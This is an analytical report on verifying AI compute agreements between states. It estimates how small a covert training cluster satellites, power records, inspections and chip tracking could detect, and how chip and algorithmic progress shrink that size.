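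How much infrared images help depends on their resolution. Each pixel from Landsat-8, a public satellite that Teague and colleagues discuss, covers a square 100 metres wide, five times the area of the 10-megawatt building. Commercial images are far sharper. SatVu (2025) released an image of the Rockdale mine with a resolution of 3.5 metres. At that resolution, the same building would fill about 160 pixels and a 12-metre container two or three.

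Aircraft and drones can photograph details a few centimetres across, from the side as well as from above. But they see only the outside of the building, and the government that controls the airspace can keep them out.

### The verdicts with and without concealment

Koopmanschap and Barten rate each method twice, once for an owner who makes no effort to hide the site and once for an owner who tries to hide it.

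| Method | Is the owner hiding the site? | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | No | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Satellite images | Yes | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft and drones | No | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
| Aircraft and drones | Yes | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Power records | No | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |
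| Power records | Yes | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |

They conclude that searchers could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody was hiding them, but could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. The 10-megawatt detection floor quoted earlier therefore applies to owners who aren't trying to hide their sites.

A violator with a cover story is trying to hide, but a disguise conceals a site less well than a tunnel does, so a disguised site probably belongs somewhere between the two ratings. Nobody has tested where it falls, and the "Yes" rows are informed opinion.

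The difference between the ratings is large when converted into training runs. At Meta's rate of work per chip, 10,000 H100s would perform about 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days. In a year, they would slightly exceed 10<sup>26</sup>, which is California's threshold. A cluster of 100,000 would reach 10<sup>26</sup> in about five weeks.

### One small test of a satellite classifier

Most of the evidence for a detection floor at 10 megawatts comes from a program for recognising data centers that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. A note in the data describes the smallest as a university cluster.

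They do not report how many sites were in the sample, how the program reached its verdicts, or how often it flagged buildings that were not data centers. The last of these matters most because, in a country with five million commercial buildings, a classifier that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce 5,000 false alarms.

Four misses are also a very small sample. A program that finds half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The perfect score above 10 megawatts is hard to interpret without the number of sites. If there were ten, a program that finds only 80% of large sites would find all ten about one time in nine.

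The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the results are consistent with a detection floor anywhere in that range. A 90-day training run at the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes between 2 and 5 megawatts. If the floor is 4 megawatts, satellites might catch some of these runs, but if it is 10, they would miss them all.

Koopmanschap and Barten write that a single study is enough to show that detection is possible at 10,000 H100-equivalents, but does not establish the smallest size anyone could detect. More effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have better tools than academics. On the other hand, the sites in Clymer's sample probably had honest owners, since a researcher can label a building as a data center only if someone already knows it is one.

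An older study of a similar problem suggests why cooling equipment is hard to recognise. *Power Plant Classification from Remote Imaging with Deep Learning* (2021) trained an image classifier to identify how power plants were cooled. It was right 99% of the time for plants that draw water from a river or the sea, which is easy to see. It was right only 70% of the time for mechanical-draft towers, which use fans to move the air, because they can resemble other structures. The 70% is probably out of date, since the data included only 22 plants with such towers and image models have improved a great deal since 2021, but the towers can still be mistaken for the structures they resemble.

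### What Epoch AI's survey can and cannot find

Epoch AI's survey of AI data centers is much larger, and people do most of the identification. As of November 6, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. A year earlier the figure was 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

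As far as anyone knows, the other 55% is not hidden. Epoch AI gives priority to the biggest sites, covers mostly the United States and, with some exceptions, leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. The tripling in a year shows how much a continued open search can find, but not how much it would still miss at the end. Epoch AI counts 15.1 gigawatts of IT power at its 96 sites. If the rest of the world's AI chips are about as efficient, they might draw around 18 gigawatts. A 5-megawatt cluster would be less than a three-thousandth of that.

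The search usually begins with a lead, such as a news story. When The New York Times reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched Madison County for freshly cleared land, found large buildings on it and compared them with a known Amazon site in Indiana. They found other sites by accident, including Amazon and Microsoft data centers near a Meta one they were looking for in New Albany, Ohio.

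In Epoch AI's experience, the combination of cooling units, a row of diesel backup generators and an electrical substation distinguishes a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. None of these signs is fully reliable. The largest AI sites increasingly have far less backup power than they would need to keep running, and substations in China are often inside plain rectangular buildings.

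Epoch AI warns that it can easily miss sites below 100 megawatts, because they attract less news and have a smaller physical footprint. By the earlier conversion, 100 megawatts is enough for a 90-day run of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, about three times the estimate for GPT-5. Koopmanschap and Barten give a floor of 10 megawatts for satellites, but that is the size at which an analyst already looking at the right building may still recognise it. Below 100 megawatts, the analyst may have no news story showing which county to search.

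Even when Epoch AI has found a site, it can be unsure of its size. It estimates power from the number of fans on each cooling unit, their diameter and the area the unit covers. Manufacturers' data suggest that the true cooling capacity could be as much as twice the estimate or as little as half. But the estimates have fallen between 77% and 118% of reference values, though Epoch AI tuned the model partly on those values.

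Analysts can also mistake the type of cooling. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. An error of a factor of two is a problem for a verifier near a legal limit, because cooling equipment that appears to serve 10 megawatts might serve 5 or 20, and an image alone could not show whether the owner should have registered the site.

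### Why a good test still produces mostly false alarms

In the earlier example, a test that caught 90% of covert sites and wrongly flagged 5% of honest ones produced about 50 false alarms among 1,000 sites, so a flagged site had less than a 2% chance of being covert. Such a test is still useful because it cuts the list from 1,000 sites to about 51.

A second test that is as accurate as the first, with unrelated errors, would leave about 2.5 false alarms and raise the chance that a remaining site is covert to about 24%. A third such test would raise it to about 85%. But each test has a 10% chance of missing the covert site, so the chance that all three flag it is about 73%.

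| Honest sites that resemble the covert one | False alarms after one test | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 250 | 12.5 |
| 2,000,000 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 250 |

The rows correspond roughly to the populations counted earlier. There were about 1,000 data centers above 10 megawatts in 2023, and 20,000 is in the middle of the range for those above 0.1 megawatts. At least 100,000 American commercial buildings have central chillers, and about two million have packaged air conditioning. Inspectors who could make 18 visits a year would need one or two good tests for the data centers above 10 megawatts, and more than three for the buildings with packaged air conditioning.

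The table overstates how well small clusters can be detected, because it uses the same test accuracy for every size. Clymer's classifier went from finding everything to finding nothing as size decreased. Smaller clusters have more look-alikes and the tests are less accurate on them, so detection stops working within a fairly narrow range of sizes.

Koopmanschap and Barten's treatment of satellite images and power records as independent, so that a building that passes one test may fail the other, is also optimistic. The assumption is reasonable for a warehouse with an oddly large electricity bill, but much less so for bitcoin mines and cold stores, which legitimately combine heavy cooling with a steady load. If the power test also flagged 90% of the legitimate mines that the satellite test had flagged, 45 of the 50 false alarms would remain, and the chance that a flagged site was covert would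 still be under 2%. The second test helps only if it measures something that differs between a legitimate mine and a covert cluster posing as one.

### What power records and informants add

Electricity records are still useful because they are exact. A utility knows how much power a customer draws and when, while an image gives only a rough estimate of size. Comparing the two can expose a false account. If the bill shows 2 megawatts and the cooling equipment looks right for 8, the site would still have cooling for 4 megawatts even if the estimate were twice the true figure, and the owner would have to explain the difference. Spare capacity or a declared generator would be an innocent explanation.

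Koopmanschap and Barten add that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own power could make private generation, which doesn't appear in the utility's records, ordinary and so less suspicious. Getting power records also requires the utility's cooperation, and a government that is breaking the agreement could withhold or falsify them.

Sensors near the site can pick up compressor vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions. They help confirm a suspicion, particularly about an underground site, but nobody can put them beside every building in a country. The signals are also hard to attribute. Teague and colleagues found that an underwater data center's transformers would hum at the same frequency as ships' generators, wind farms and pumping stations.

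Informants help in a different way, by shortening the list of sites before any test begins. If a former employee can say only that the cluster is in a certain town, and the town has ten candidate sites, the test from the earlier example would wrongly flag about half a site on average. A flagged site would then have about a two-in-three chance of being covert. To help as much in the thousand-site case, better satellite cameras would have to cut false alarms about a hundredfold.

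Small clusters have fewer potential informants. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about the site independently has a 1% chance of talking in a given year. The chance that at least one talks within a year is 87% if 200 people know and 18% if 20 do. Smaller clusters also leave fewer building permits, sales records and company documents, so there is less evidence to make up for the poorer images of these sites.

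### Which cover stories a visit ends

An inspector inside the building can see which machines are there, and for most disguises that settles the matter.

| Cover story | What the inspector would find | Does one visit settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mine | AI servers where there should be mining machines | Yes |
| Cold store or factory | Server racks and liquid cooling | Yes |
| Ordinary data center with no AI chips | AI chips in the racks | Yes, if the inspector may open them |
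| Undeclared AI cloud | AI chips missing from the register | Yes, if the site is large enough to need declaring |
| Declared AI cloud | The chips the owner declared | No |
| Mine converted to AI hosting, and declared | The chips the owner declared | No |

The ordinary data center deserves more attention as a cover story, because satellites probably cannot distinguish it from an AI data center and there are thousands of legitimate ones. However, an inspector could easily tell them apart on a visit because the chips are different.

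A visit settles these cases only if the inspector can enter every room. A real mine could occupy the front of a building and a cluster the back, so the inspector should compare the power drawn by the machines they are shown with the total entering the site. The inspector also has to arrive before the operator removes the equipment. A 10-megawatt hall is hard to empty in a few days, while a 100-kilowatt cluster in a container could be gone by the next morning.

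The most important visits are challenge inspections, which a party can demand at a place it suspects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted an agreement that would give the United States and China this right, and its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* discusses using such inspections against decentralized training. Inspectors who found one site might find evidence there linking it to the others and expose the whole operation, even if the operators had tried to disguise the traffic between sites. MIRI thinks these inspections and its other proposed methods together make it "highly unlikely" that such an operation could stay secret. But MIRI is an advocate judging its own proposal, and inspectors would still need a reason to visit the first site.

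## Allowing for better chips and better algorithms

Satellites recognise data centers by their cooling equipment, so the smallest data center they can recognise, about 10 megawatts, should change only as fast as cameras and cooling designs do. The power a violator needs to train a model of a given ability falls much faster, because gains from better chips (less power for the same FLOP) and better algorithms (fewer FLOP for the same ability) multiply. If chips improve 1.4-fold in a year and algorithms threefold, that power falls 4.2-fold, so a violator who needs a 5-megawatt cluster today would need one of about 1.2 megawatts a year later.

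### More computing from each megawatt

Scher and Thiergart cite an Epoch AI estimate that computing per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a slightly lower rate, with efficiency doubling every two years, and its *AI energy use* page, which has entries up to September 2026, still gives roughly 40% a year. Chips from the same period also differ in efficiency. In the 2024 comparison, Meta's in-house MTIA chip reached up to 2.1 trillion FLOP/s per watt in the 16-bit format, against 1.4 trillion for the H100, a gap equal to about a year of progress.

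Epoch AI expects Google's Omaha site to grow from 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts of IT power in 2026 to 904,000 on 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028. IT power per H100-equivalent would fall from about 1.2 kilowatts to 0.44, so 10 megawatts of IT power would support about 23,000 H100-equivalents in 2028, compared with about 8,400 now. With Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling, a 10-megawatt grid connection could supply about 7,000 now and 19,000 in 2028.

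The site averages mix old buildings with new ones, and the individual buildings differ much more.

| Building at Omaha | Starts operating | IT power per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents on 10 MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 2.0 kW | 5,100 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 1.6 kW | 6,100 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 0.71 kW | 14,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 0.26 kW | 38,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 0.20 kW | 51,000 |

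A violator who could buy new chips would probably fill a small hall with one generation of them, so the newest building is a better guide than the average. But the last two rows are uncertain, because in May 2026 the land for buildings 4 and 5 was still empty, and Epoch AI had to guess when they would open and which chips Google would put in them. The three existing buildings imply a gain of about 1.6-fold a year, while the projection for the next two implies nearly 1.9-fold. Epoch AI also counts computing in 8-bit operations, which makes chips designed for that format look better.

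Even on the cautious figure of 19,000 H100-equivalents, a 90-day run at the satellite floor of 10 megawatts would reach about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2028, compared with 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> now. This assumes that each H100-equivalent would do as much work as each of Meta's H100s did.

The price of computing is also falling. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more computing each year since 2023. Lower prices let more actors afford a site, though they don't change how it looks. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that as the computing needed to break an agreement falls, more actors become able to break it, which makes enforcement more expensive even where it still works.

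### Measuring the gain from algorithms

Chip makers publish the speed and power of their chips, but nobody publishes a comparable figure for algorithms. Researchers have to infer algorithmic gains by comparing models that differ in age, size and training data all at once, and their central estimates range from about twofold to sixtyfold a year.

The threefold figure that Scher and Thiergart use comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They gathered more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two collections of text that researchers use to measure how well a model predicts the next word. They then used a statistical model to separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. They estimated that the computing needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months. The 95% confidence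 interval was five to 14 months, which is equivalent to a gain of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out what developers have since learned about post-training.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured ability more broadly. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to place all the models on a single scale, including models that had never taken the same test. They then assumed that

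*ability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b*

where *k* is how much ability extra computing buys and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that one developer had trained with the same recipe. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* had risen by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a fixed ability had fallen each year by a factor of

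*e<sup>0.297 ÷ 0.168</sup> ≈ 6*

The result depends heavily on *k*, which is estimated from only twelve models. The original Llama family implies a fivefold gain, Llama 2 fourfold and Llama 3.1 twentyfold, and the confidence intervals range from 1 to 50. The researchers distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it. Without it, the estimate would be not far above the older threefold one. When they tracked the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

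The highest figures appear in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, who also co-wrote the verification paper with Thiergart. Scher used a simpler method, dividing an index that averages ten benchmarks into levels. For each level, he took the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less computing than any earlier model and drew a line through them, whose slope gives the yearly fall in computing. The median fall across the levels was sixteenfold a year, and an average weighted by how much he trusted each level was 57-fold. His own estimate is about twentyfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to two hundredfold.

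Scher checked his result against two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The newer one came out about seven and a half months after the older, took roughly a tenth of the computing to train and got better scores. That pace is equivalent to about a fortyfold reduction in computing per year. The newer model needed about 7.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, so in less than eight months the computing needed to match the older model fell from several times the strictest proposed limit of 10<sup>24</sup> to below it. Part of the saving is offset when the model is used, because it writes out long chains of reasoning, which Scher notes makes it more expensive to run than the older one.

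### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement is about what to count. The older estimate by Ho and colleagues measures how much methods improved over a decade, while Scher's measures how quickly others can match something that already exists. Catching up is easier because the follower knows the goal is reachable, can copy published methods, and can train on a stronger model's answers. The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues excludes models they believed to be distilled. Scher thinks these models should be counted because developers will go on using existing models to train new ones. His argument is convincing for a covert project that wants to reproduce a known ability and has open models to learn from, but it doesn't apply to a project that wants to go beyond everyone else.

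A critic who commented on Scher's post thought that two models had distorted the result. Meta and xAI had used so much computing on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 that almost any later model of equal ability would look like a breakthrough in efficiency. Scher removed both models and got an average of 44-fold, with the median still at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. But the lines are still fragile because a few models can determine the slope, which is how one level of the index showed a gain of 30,000-fold a year.

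Scher and his critic also made forecasts for the year to September 2026, starting from a DeepSeek model that took 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. Scher expected another model to match its score with a twentieth of the computing, and the critic expected it to take about a thirteenth. Their forecasts were close, but the critic still doubted whether scores measure real progress, since developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks.

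Another possible reason for the high figures is that much of the gain comes from data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by a researcher who contributed to some of the earlier estimates, compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3. They came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient, but its design is not that different. Cleaner text and distillation might account for some of the gap. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original's ability with about 3% of the training computing. A violator can save computing this way only after somebody has trained the larger model.

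The review's best guess, with post-training included, is a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. Its author says the evidence is weak. His own threefold estimate assumed that all companies have equally good methods at any given time, and another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that the true growth rate could therefore be up to nine times slower. Still, simpler comparisons also point to a gain of several times a year. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took as much computing to train as GPT-3 and does much better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a two- to fivefold gain a year.

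Three estimates made by different methods also fall around three- to fourfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists the 2024 estimate, Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold, and a study of falling prices that found about threefold after allowing for cheaper chips. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the price study measures the cost of running a model, not of training one.

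The gain from better algorithms may also depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, compared small transformers, the modern kind of model, with LSTMs, an older kind. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP the transformer was about six times as efficient, and at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> about 26 times. Extrapolating the trend to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP implies an overall efficiency gain of more than 20,000-fold, or 2.2-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of that gain, and a better balance between model size and training data accounts for most of the rest. On this account, progress comes in rare jumps and benefits large runs most.

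Their largest experiments used about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, a millionth of the smallest run considered here, so the extrapolation is speculative. If the pattern holds at larger scales, the computing needed for a given ability will fall more slowly the smaller it gets, and a forecast that assumes a constant rate will exaggerate how small a dangerous run can become.

### Years until the power falls tenfold

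Suppose that chips do *h* times as much computing per watt each year, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of *a*. After *T* years, the power needed has fallen by a factor of *(h × a)<sup>T</sup>*. Setting that factor to ten gives

*years for a tenfold fall = ln 10 ÷ ln (h × a)*

Floor space falls as power falls. The table applies the formula to each estimate with chip gains of 1.4 and 1.6, and with no chip gain in one column.

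| Algorithm gain per year | Source | Old chips only | Chips improve 1.4× a year | Chips improve 1.6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2× | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.9 years | 2.0 years | 1.8 years |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.1 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 1.3 years | 1.1 years | 1.0 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI's review | 1.0 years | 0.9 years | 0.8 years |
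| 16× | MIRI, median | 0.8 years | 0.7 years | 0.7 years |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 0.6 years | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |

The disagreement over chips barely matters, since the last two columns never differ by more than three months. The choice of algorithm estimate matters more, especially at the slow end. Raising the estimate from 2.2-fold to sixfold shortens the time for a tenfold fall by almost a year, while raising it from sixteenfold to sixtyfold shortens it by less than three months. An analyst doesn't have to settle the argument over Scher's highest figures, because any estimate above about tenfold gives a tenfold fall in less than a year.

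For a reduction other than tenfold, the analyst replaces ln 10 with the natural logarithm of the reduction factor. A 90-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 50 megawatts on H100s, five times the satellite floor of 10 megawatts. If chips improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms threefold, the cluster needed to train a model of the same ability shrinks to that floor in a little over 13 months. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead, it takes about seven months.

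The formula becomes less reliable the further ahead it is projected. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and chips 1.4-fold, a cluster that needs 5 megawatts today would need only 8 kilowatts in three years, which is what half a dozen H100s draw now. That might be right, but no one has seen such a trend continue down to a handful of chips, and the experiments on small models suggest it will slow down.

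The rate of algorithmic progress also changes the length of run that needs the fewest chips. If algorithms improve *a*-fold per year, that length is 1 ÷ ln *a* years, or about eleven months at threefold, seven at sixfold and five at tenfold. To have in two years the ability that 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP gives today, the violator would need about 3,000 H100s at threefold, 1,300 at sixfold and 600 at tenfold. The site would therefore draw anywhere from about 4 megawatts to less than one, depending on which of these three credible estimates is used.

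### Whether a covert project gets the full gain

The "old chips only" column assumes that the parties track every new chip, so a violator has only its existing hidden stock. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the cluster needed for a given training run then takes 2.1 years to shrink tenfold, instead of 1.6. If they improve tenfold a year, tracking delays that shrinkage by only about six weeks. Tracking helps far more by keeping the hidden stock from growing than by keeping newer chips out of it.

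Koopmanschap and Barten see a limit to tracking in the longer run. A secret factory for advanced chips is not feasible today, but it might become feasible if a violator needed fewer and simpler chips. They expect such a factory to remain easier to find than the clusters it supplied.

A violator would also need access to the better algorithms. The strongest developers keep many of their methods secret, and a covert team can't easily hire from them. Yet other developers have not fallen far behind. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months and with less computing, and the Epoch AI review suggests that distillation may have helped. A government that steals secrets could do even better.

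A violator that had to find improvements by itself would progress much more slowly, because testing ideas takes computing power. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small experiments but fail in large ones. A team with a thousand hidden chips could run only the small experiments, so it would depend on research published elsewhere. The agreement would limit that research too, because if no one may carry out large training runs, no one learns which methods work at that scale. A covert project would also have no newer large models to distill.

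It is unknown how much an agreement could slow algorithmic progress. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the effect of research bans to future work, and the published growth rates all come from years of almost unrestricted research. Under the formula, if restrictions cut the algorithmic gain from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the number of old chips needed would take 5.7 years to fall tenfold instead of 2.1. During the extra years, inspectors could look for the hidden chips, and some of the chips would fail.

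Automation has the opposite effect. Scher and Thiergart note that improving algorithms is mostly research and programming, which AI systems may take over relatively early. The Epoch AI review expects a shortage of computing to hold back any runaway acceleration, but gives about a 15% chance that automated research would bring a hundred-thousandfold gain within a year. At that speed, the power needed would fall tenfold about every ten weeks, and any treaty limit would be out of date before the parties could agree on a new one.

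### Fixed and relative danger

Some dangers arise once a model reaches a fixed level of ability, however good other models have become. One example is a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. An agreement aimed at such dangers would have to lower a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to 10<sup>24</sup> in about two years if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, and in one year if they became ten times as efficient.

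Other dangers depend on who is ahead. Scher and Thiergart describe a "performance effect" in which better algorithms help everyone, so whoever has the most computing continues to have the strongest models. If the parties mainly fear that a rival will take the lead, they may need to watch only the largest clusters. Epoch AI calculates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A violator with a fixed stock of hidden chips would fall behind at that rate even if it copied every new method immediately.

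On the ability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the leading models gained about 0.55 points a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would add about 0.3 points a year to a model trained with a constant amount of computing. The covert model would therefore improve but fall behind the leaders by roughly a quarter of a point a year. After two years, the gap would have grown by about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The 0.3 estimate could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5, and at the top of that range the gap would hardly grow.

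A model that is far behind may also do less damage, because defenders have better ones. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and most of it belongs to companies that want to prevent attacks. They could use stronger models to find and repair the software flaws that a covert model might exploit. Stronger models help less against a pathogen. They might design a vaccine quickly, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to patients. The fall in the hardware needed to train a model of a given ability is therefore a more serious problem for biological weapons than for hacking.

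The argument that a covert model will fall behind also assumes that the leaders keep advancing, which many of the proposed agreements would prevent. Suppose the strongest lawful model, trained before a ban, took 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and a violator can manage only 10<sup>25</sup> in secret. The violator catches up once algorithms have improved a hundredfold, which takes about four years if they improve threefold a year and two if they improve tenfold. Lawful developers could use the new methods too, but only in runs below the limit. If that limit were 10<sup>24</sup>, the violator could use ten times as much computing as any of them. A ban on large runs that left research alone would therefore give the parties a head start of a few years, in which they would have to find the hidden chips.

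## Testing whether a frontier-scale cluster could be hidden

A ban on large training runs gives the parties a few years to find hidden chips, and their task depends on how many chips a violator could hide. A cluster below about 10 megawatts can pass for something ordinary. The leading companies' sites are much larger: Colossus 2, Abilene and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta average nearly a million H100-equivalents each and, with cooling, roughly 1,000 megawatts. This section counts a cluster as frontier scale if it has at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, about a tenth of that size. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would still draw 120 to 150 megawatts, and in a year it could perform slightly more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the threshold in the most permissive published bans.

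### How far apart the experts are

Rahman, writing for MIRI in 2026, argues that nobody could hide a frontier-scale site. Scher and Thiergart think a state could covertly supply hundreds of megawatts to a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten say a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

Much of this disagreement disappears when all three positions are converted to megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten's range runs from about 10 to 150 megawatts. If "hundreds of megawatts" means 200 to 500, Scher and Thiergart's state could run between 130,000 and 450,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the chips. Rahman's claim is easiest to defend for sites of around 1,000 megawatts. The range still in dispute is therefore roughly 150 to 500 megawatts.

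Scher and Thiergart's point concerns electricity supply, but a violator also has to get rid of heat. A state could keep a 300-megawatt site off the grid by burning gas beside it. But a gas plant that turns half its fuel into electricity releases the other half as heat, and the computers turn the electricity into heat too, so the site would shed about 600 megawatts in all.

A cover story is also much weaker at this size. The bitcoin industry uses enough power for at most 145 mines of 150 megawatts worldwide. A remote test that wrongly flagged 5% of them would produce about seven false alarms, fewer than half the visits New START allowed in a year. One visit is enough to expose a false mine. A declared cloud is the exception, because its chips are where the owner says they are.

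### What the chip records rule out

Searchers can count chips instead of looking for buildings. Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, so outsiders can estimate how many exist and ask who has them. Koopmanschap and Barten do this with Epoch AI's chip ownership figures.

| Owner | Chips | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Companies to which Epoch AI traced the chips | 15.7 million | 78% |
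| Attributed to China | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Others, including smaller known companies and unknown owners | 3.36 million | 17% |
| All | 20.2 million | 100% |

Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could also trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, because a violator can install only chips that have been made. They reduce 4.5 million to one million by judgement, without a calculation.

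If each chip is roughly one H100-equivalent, a million of them in one place would match the largest known data centers, so the records alone don't rule out a hidden site even at the frontier. But such a site is implausible because of its power use and heat, and because the missing chips are probably spread among many small firms and universities.

The bound also assumes that a violator would use untraced chips. Epoch AI has traced the 15.7 million to companies, but that doesn't show which buildings they are in. Suppose a government told a company with a million chips to declare 900,000 and write off the rest as broken or resold. The hidden 100,000 would be less than 1% of the traced group, which looks safest. To close this gap, inspectors would have to match each owner's purchases with the chips they can count at its sites.

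The bound also rises as the industry grows. A million chips is about 5% of 20.2 million. If the world had 200 million H100-equivalents and investigators still could not account for 5% of them, 10 million would be missing.

### What smuggling adds

Smuggling to China gives some idea of how many chips can go unrecorded when a government is trying to stop them. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smugglers evading American export controls had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000, and the higher estimates allow for undetected smuggling.

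Most of these chips are probably missing from the Chinese row in the table. Epoch AI estimates that the 300,000 equal about a quarter of the computing that China bought legally or made itself, which implies a legal stock of about 1.2 million, close to the 1.12 million listed for China in the ownership figures. The smuggled chips are more likely to be among the 3.36 million with other owners, or among the traced ones if a known company bought them before they were diverted.

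Shipping records show very little of the trade. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or about 450 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. That is less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's median estimate, but 450 H100s could still complete a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 11 weeks.

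C4ADS also examined Megaspeed, which press reports describe as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion worth between 2022 and 2025, which would be about 150,000 chips at the same assumed price. C4ADS found an opaque ownership structure with possible ties to China, though such ties would not show that any of the hardware went there. The case does show that a company can import hardware on this scale even when outsiders cannot clearly identify its owners.

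By Epoch AI's median estimate, enough chips have been smuggled into China to fill more than six clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents, but those chips are not necessarily hidden. They are spread among many buyers, and a Chinese firm that has evaded an American rule has no obvious reason to disguise its building. Smuggling would make verification difficult once an agreement required China to declare its chips. Chinese officials could find out where the smuggled chips were, while American officials would not know how many to expect.

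### How Plan A arrives at its estimate

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China regulate AI together and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation. One of the scenario's supplements estimates how much computing power a covert project could obtain.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed some of the scenario's text, says the two governments would first take joint control of new chip production. Most existing chips are in data centers too large to hide, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. The governments would then move the chips to licensed data centers where each side could send auditors. According to the post, the group expects investigators to find 98.5%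 of all existing chips.

That 98.5% is close to the pessimistic end of the supplement's range. The supplement assumes that China competently diverts chips, starting a year before the deal, and that the United States also carries out its side competently. It estimates that China could then acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The group sees a 20% chance that the true figure lies outside this range.

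The range refers to the world's computing, although Astral Codex Ten later writes as if it applied to China's. If smuggled chips are a third of China's total, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is a tenth of the world's stock, so 1.4% of the world's computing would be about 14% of China's. An American official could then be confident of having found only about six in every seven Chinese chips.

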